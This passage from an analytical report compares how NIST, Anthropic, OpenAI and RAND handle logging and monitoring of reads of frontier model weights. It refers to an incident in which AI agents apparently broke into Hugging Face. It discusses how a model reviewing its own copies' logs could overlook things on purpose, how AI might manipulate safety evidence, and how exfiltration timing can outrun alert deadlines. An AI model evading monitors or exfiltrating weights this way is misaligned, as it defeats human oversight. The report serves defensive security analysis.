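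The draft also does not settle how far a company may monitor its own staff. It puts the monitoring methods in a separate document and lists California and Illinois as states where legal restrictions might make monitoring difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in California, so they would need to resolve that question before relying on PM-12.

### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST is writing its own overlays, which would carry more official weight than the task force's draft. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes five planned uses:

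- adapting and using generative AI, such as a chatbot
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents together
- developing AI systems

On October 20, 2026, NIST renamed the project, previously called COSAiS, to comply with an executive order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence."

The developer overlay would matter most for frontier weights, and NIST names model weights as a component the overlays may address. So far the project has produced a concept paper, in August 2025, and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay, in January 2026. Without a developer overlay, no official document shows which AU controls suit a cluster that holds frontier weights or how to set their parameters. A developer has to decide this itself or borrow from rules written for office systems.

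### Anthropic's "eyes on everything"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version that took effect on July 8, 2026, sets a goal of "eyes on everything" for the company's internal AI development. Anthropic intends to keep logs of "all critical AI-development activities" in one place and use AI to search them for security threats and for concerning behavior by employees or AI systems. It would also look for training that departs from the principles it has published for its models.

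Anthropic's plan doesn't mention reading the weights, though that is surely a critical activity. It also doesn't specify which events to record, how long to keep the logs or how soon somebody must look at an alert. Anthropic could fulfill the plan with a central store of logs that doesn't include any weight reads.

The logging plan applies once a developer reaches a capability threshold for automated research. A developer reaches it when its models could replace its research staff at a competitive cost, or when AI progress has doubled its earlier pace or is expected to, plausibly in large part because of AI. Anthropic said in a November 2026 securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress based on its expectations, so the logging plan presumably applies now.

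The policy is less clear about how firmly the plan binds Anthropic. The company draws the plans in this part of the policy from other sections and from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets that it will grade itself on rather than hard commitments. At the same threshold, it recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's SL4, which would include logs that hardware protects from editing. But it says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

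Having AI read the logs is probably the only way to review so many of them, and Hugging Face's investigation showed how much time it can save. But a model that reviews the records of its own copies could overlook something on purpose. In the same part of the policy, Anthropic warns that AI systems at this level might be able to manipulate the evidence used to judge their safety. Having a different model review the records again would help, as would having people check a random sample of the cleared records.

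Under the policy, Anthropic will publish the status of this work in its Risk Reports, and at least one expert with no stake in the company will review the reports.

### OpenAI's changes after July 2026

In the technical report on the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's changes include a common baseline of monitoring across its research systems. The baseline includes identity and access management, networking and "control-plane activity," which means commands such as creating a server or changing a permission. Reading a stored file is normally a data-plane operation, like the AWS data events described earlier. The plan doesn't mention reads of model weights, though the baseline may still cover them because the list isn't exhaustive.

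OpenAI is making other changes that could fill that gap. It is installing more sensors on its servers to detect unusual workloads and programs that gain extra privileges. It is also adding deception-based tripwires, which could include decoy checkpoints, and automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. A probe could also test the log by reading a weight file and checking that a record of the read reaches the log.

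The plan's only deadlines apply to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which automated systems check an AI agent's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehavior, including data exfiltration. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a concerning finding. The most severe alerts page someone at any time. If the teams can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

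This improves on the response to the June 27 alert because staff now need a reason to let the activity continue. OpenAI says, with hindsight, that the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Weights could still be stolen within the hour these deadlines allow. If both half-hours ran in full, the pause would come just before a 4-bit copy of the example cluster's weights finished transferring at 1 Gbit/s, which takes 67 minutes. At 10 Gbit/s, the full weights would have left half an hour before the pause. The deadlines also don't cover theft by people, because an engineer who copied the weight files by hand, or an intruder running an ordinary script, would leave no chain of thought to examine.

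### How the commitments compare

"Not given" in the table means that the measures or plans described above don't specify it.

| | Events recorded | Retention | Time to review or alert | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, security levels | access to weights (SL1); all sensitive interactions (SL2) | not given | not given, but responders on call at all hours from SL2 | outside penetration test from SL2; an elite team with employee credentials from SL3 |
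| Thiergart and colleagues, SL5 draft | attestation, escorted visits, bandwidth leaving enclaves | not given | not given | not given for logs; the company's own security chief or site manager accredits its buildings |
| NIST, overlay for developers | no draft published | no draft published | no draft published | no draft published |
| Anthropic, "eyes on everything" | all critical AI-development activities | not given | not given | at least one outside reviewer of Risk Reports |
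| OpenAI, plan after July 2026 | identity, network and control-plane activity; server sensors; agents' reasoning and actions | not given | 30 minutes to notify staff, as a goal, for agents' reasoning and actions only | outside experts examined the July incident; no regular check given |

The table covers only these five. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also deal with security.

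The missing retention periods are the hardest gap in the table to excuse, because records of file openings cost very little to store and Google needed old records to reconstruct Ding's uploads.

Developers are probably withholding some details deliberately. RAND advises companies at SL4 to treat the details of their weight security as sensitive. A thief could use some of them, such as which checkpoints are decoys or how much traffic sets off an alarm, but would gain little from knowing that a company keeps its access records for three years. A developer could also let an outside reviewer run the test suggested earlier, asking who and what read a particular weight file, and publish only whether the answer was right.
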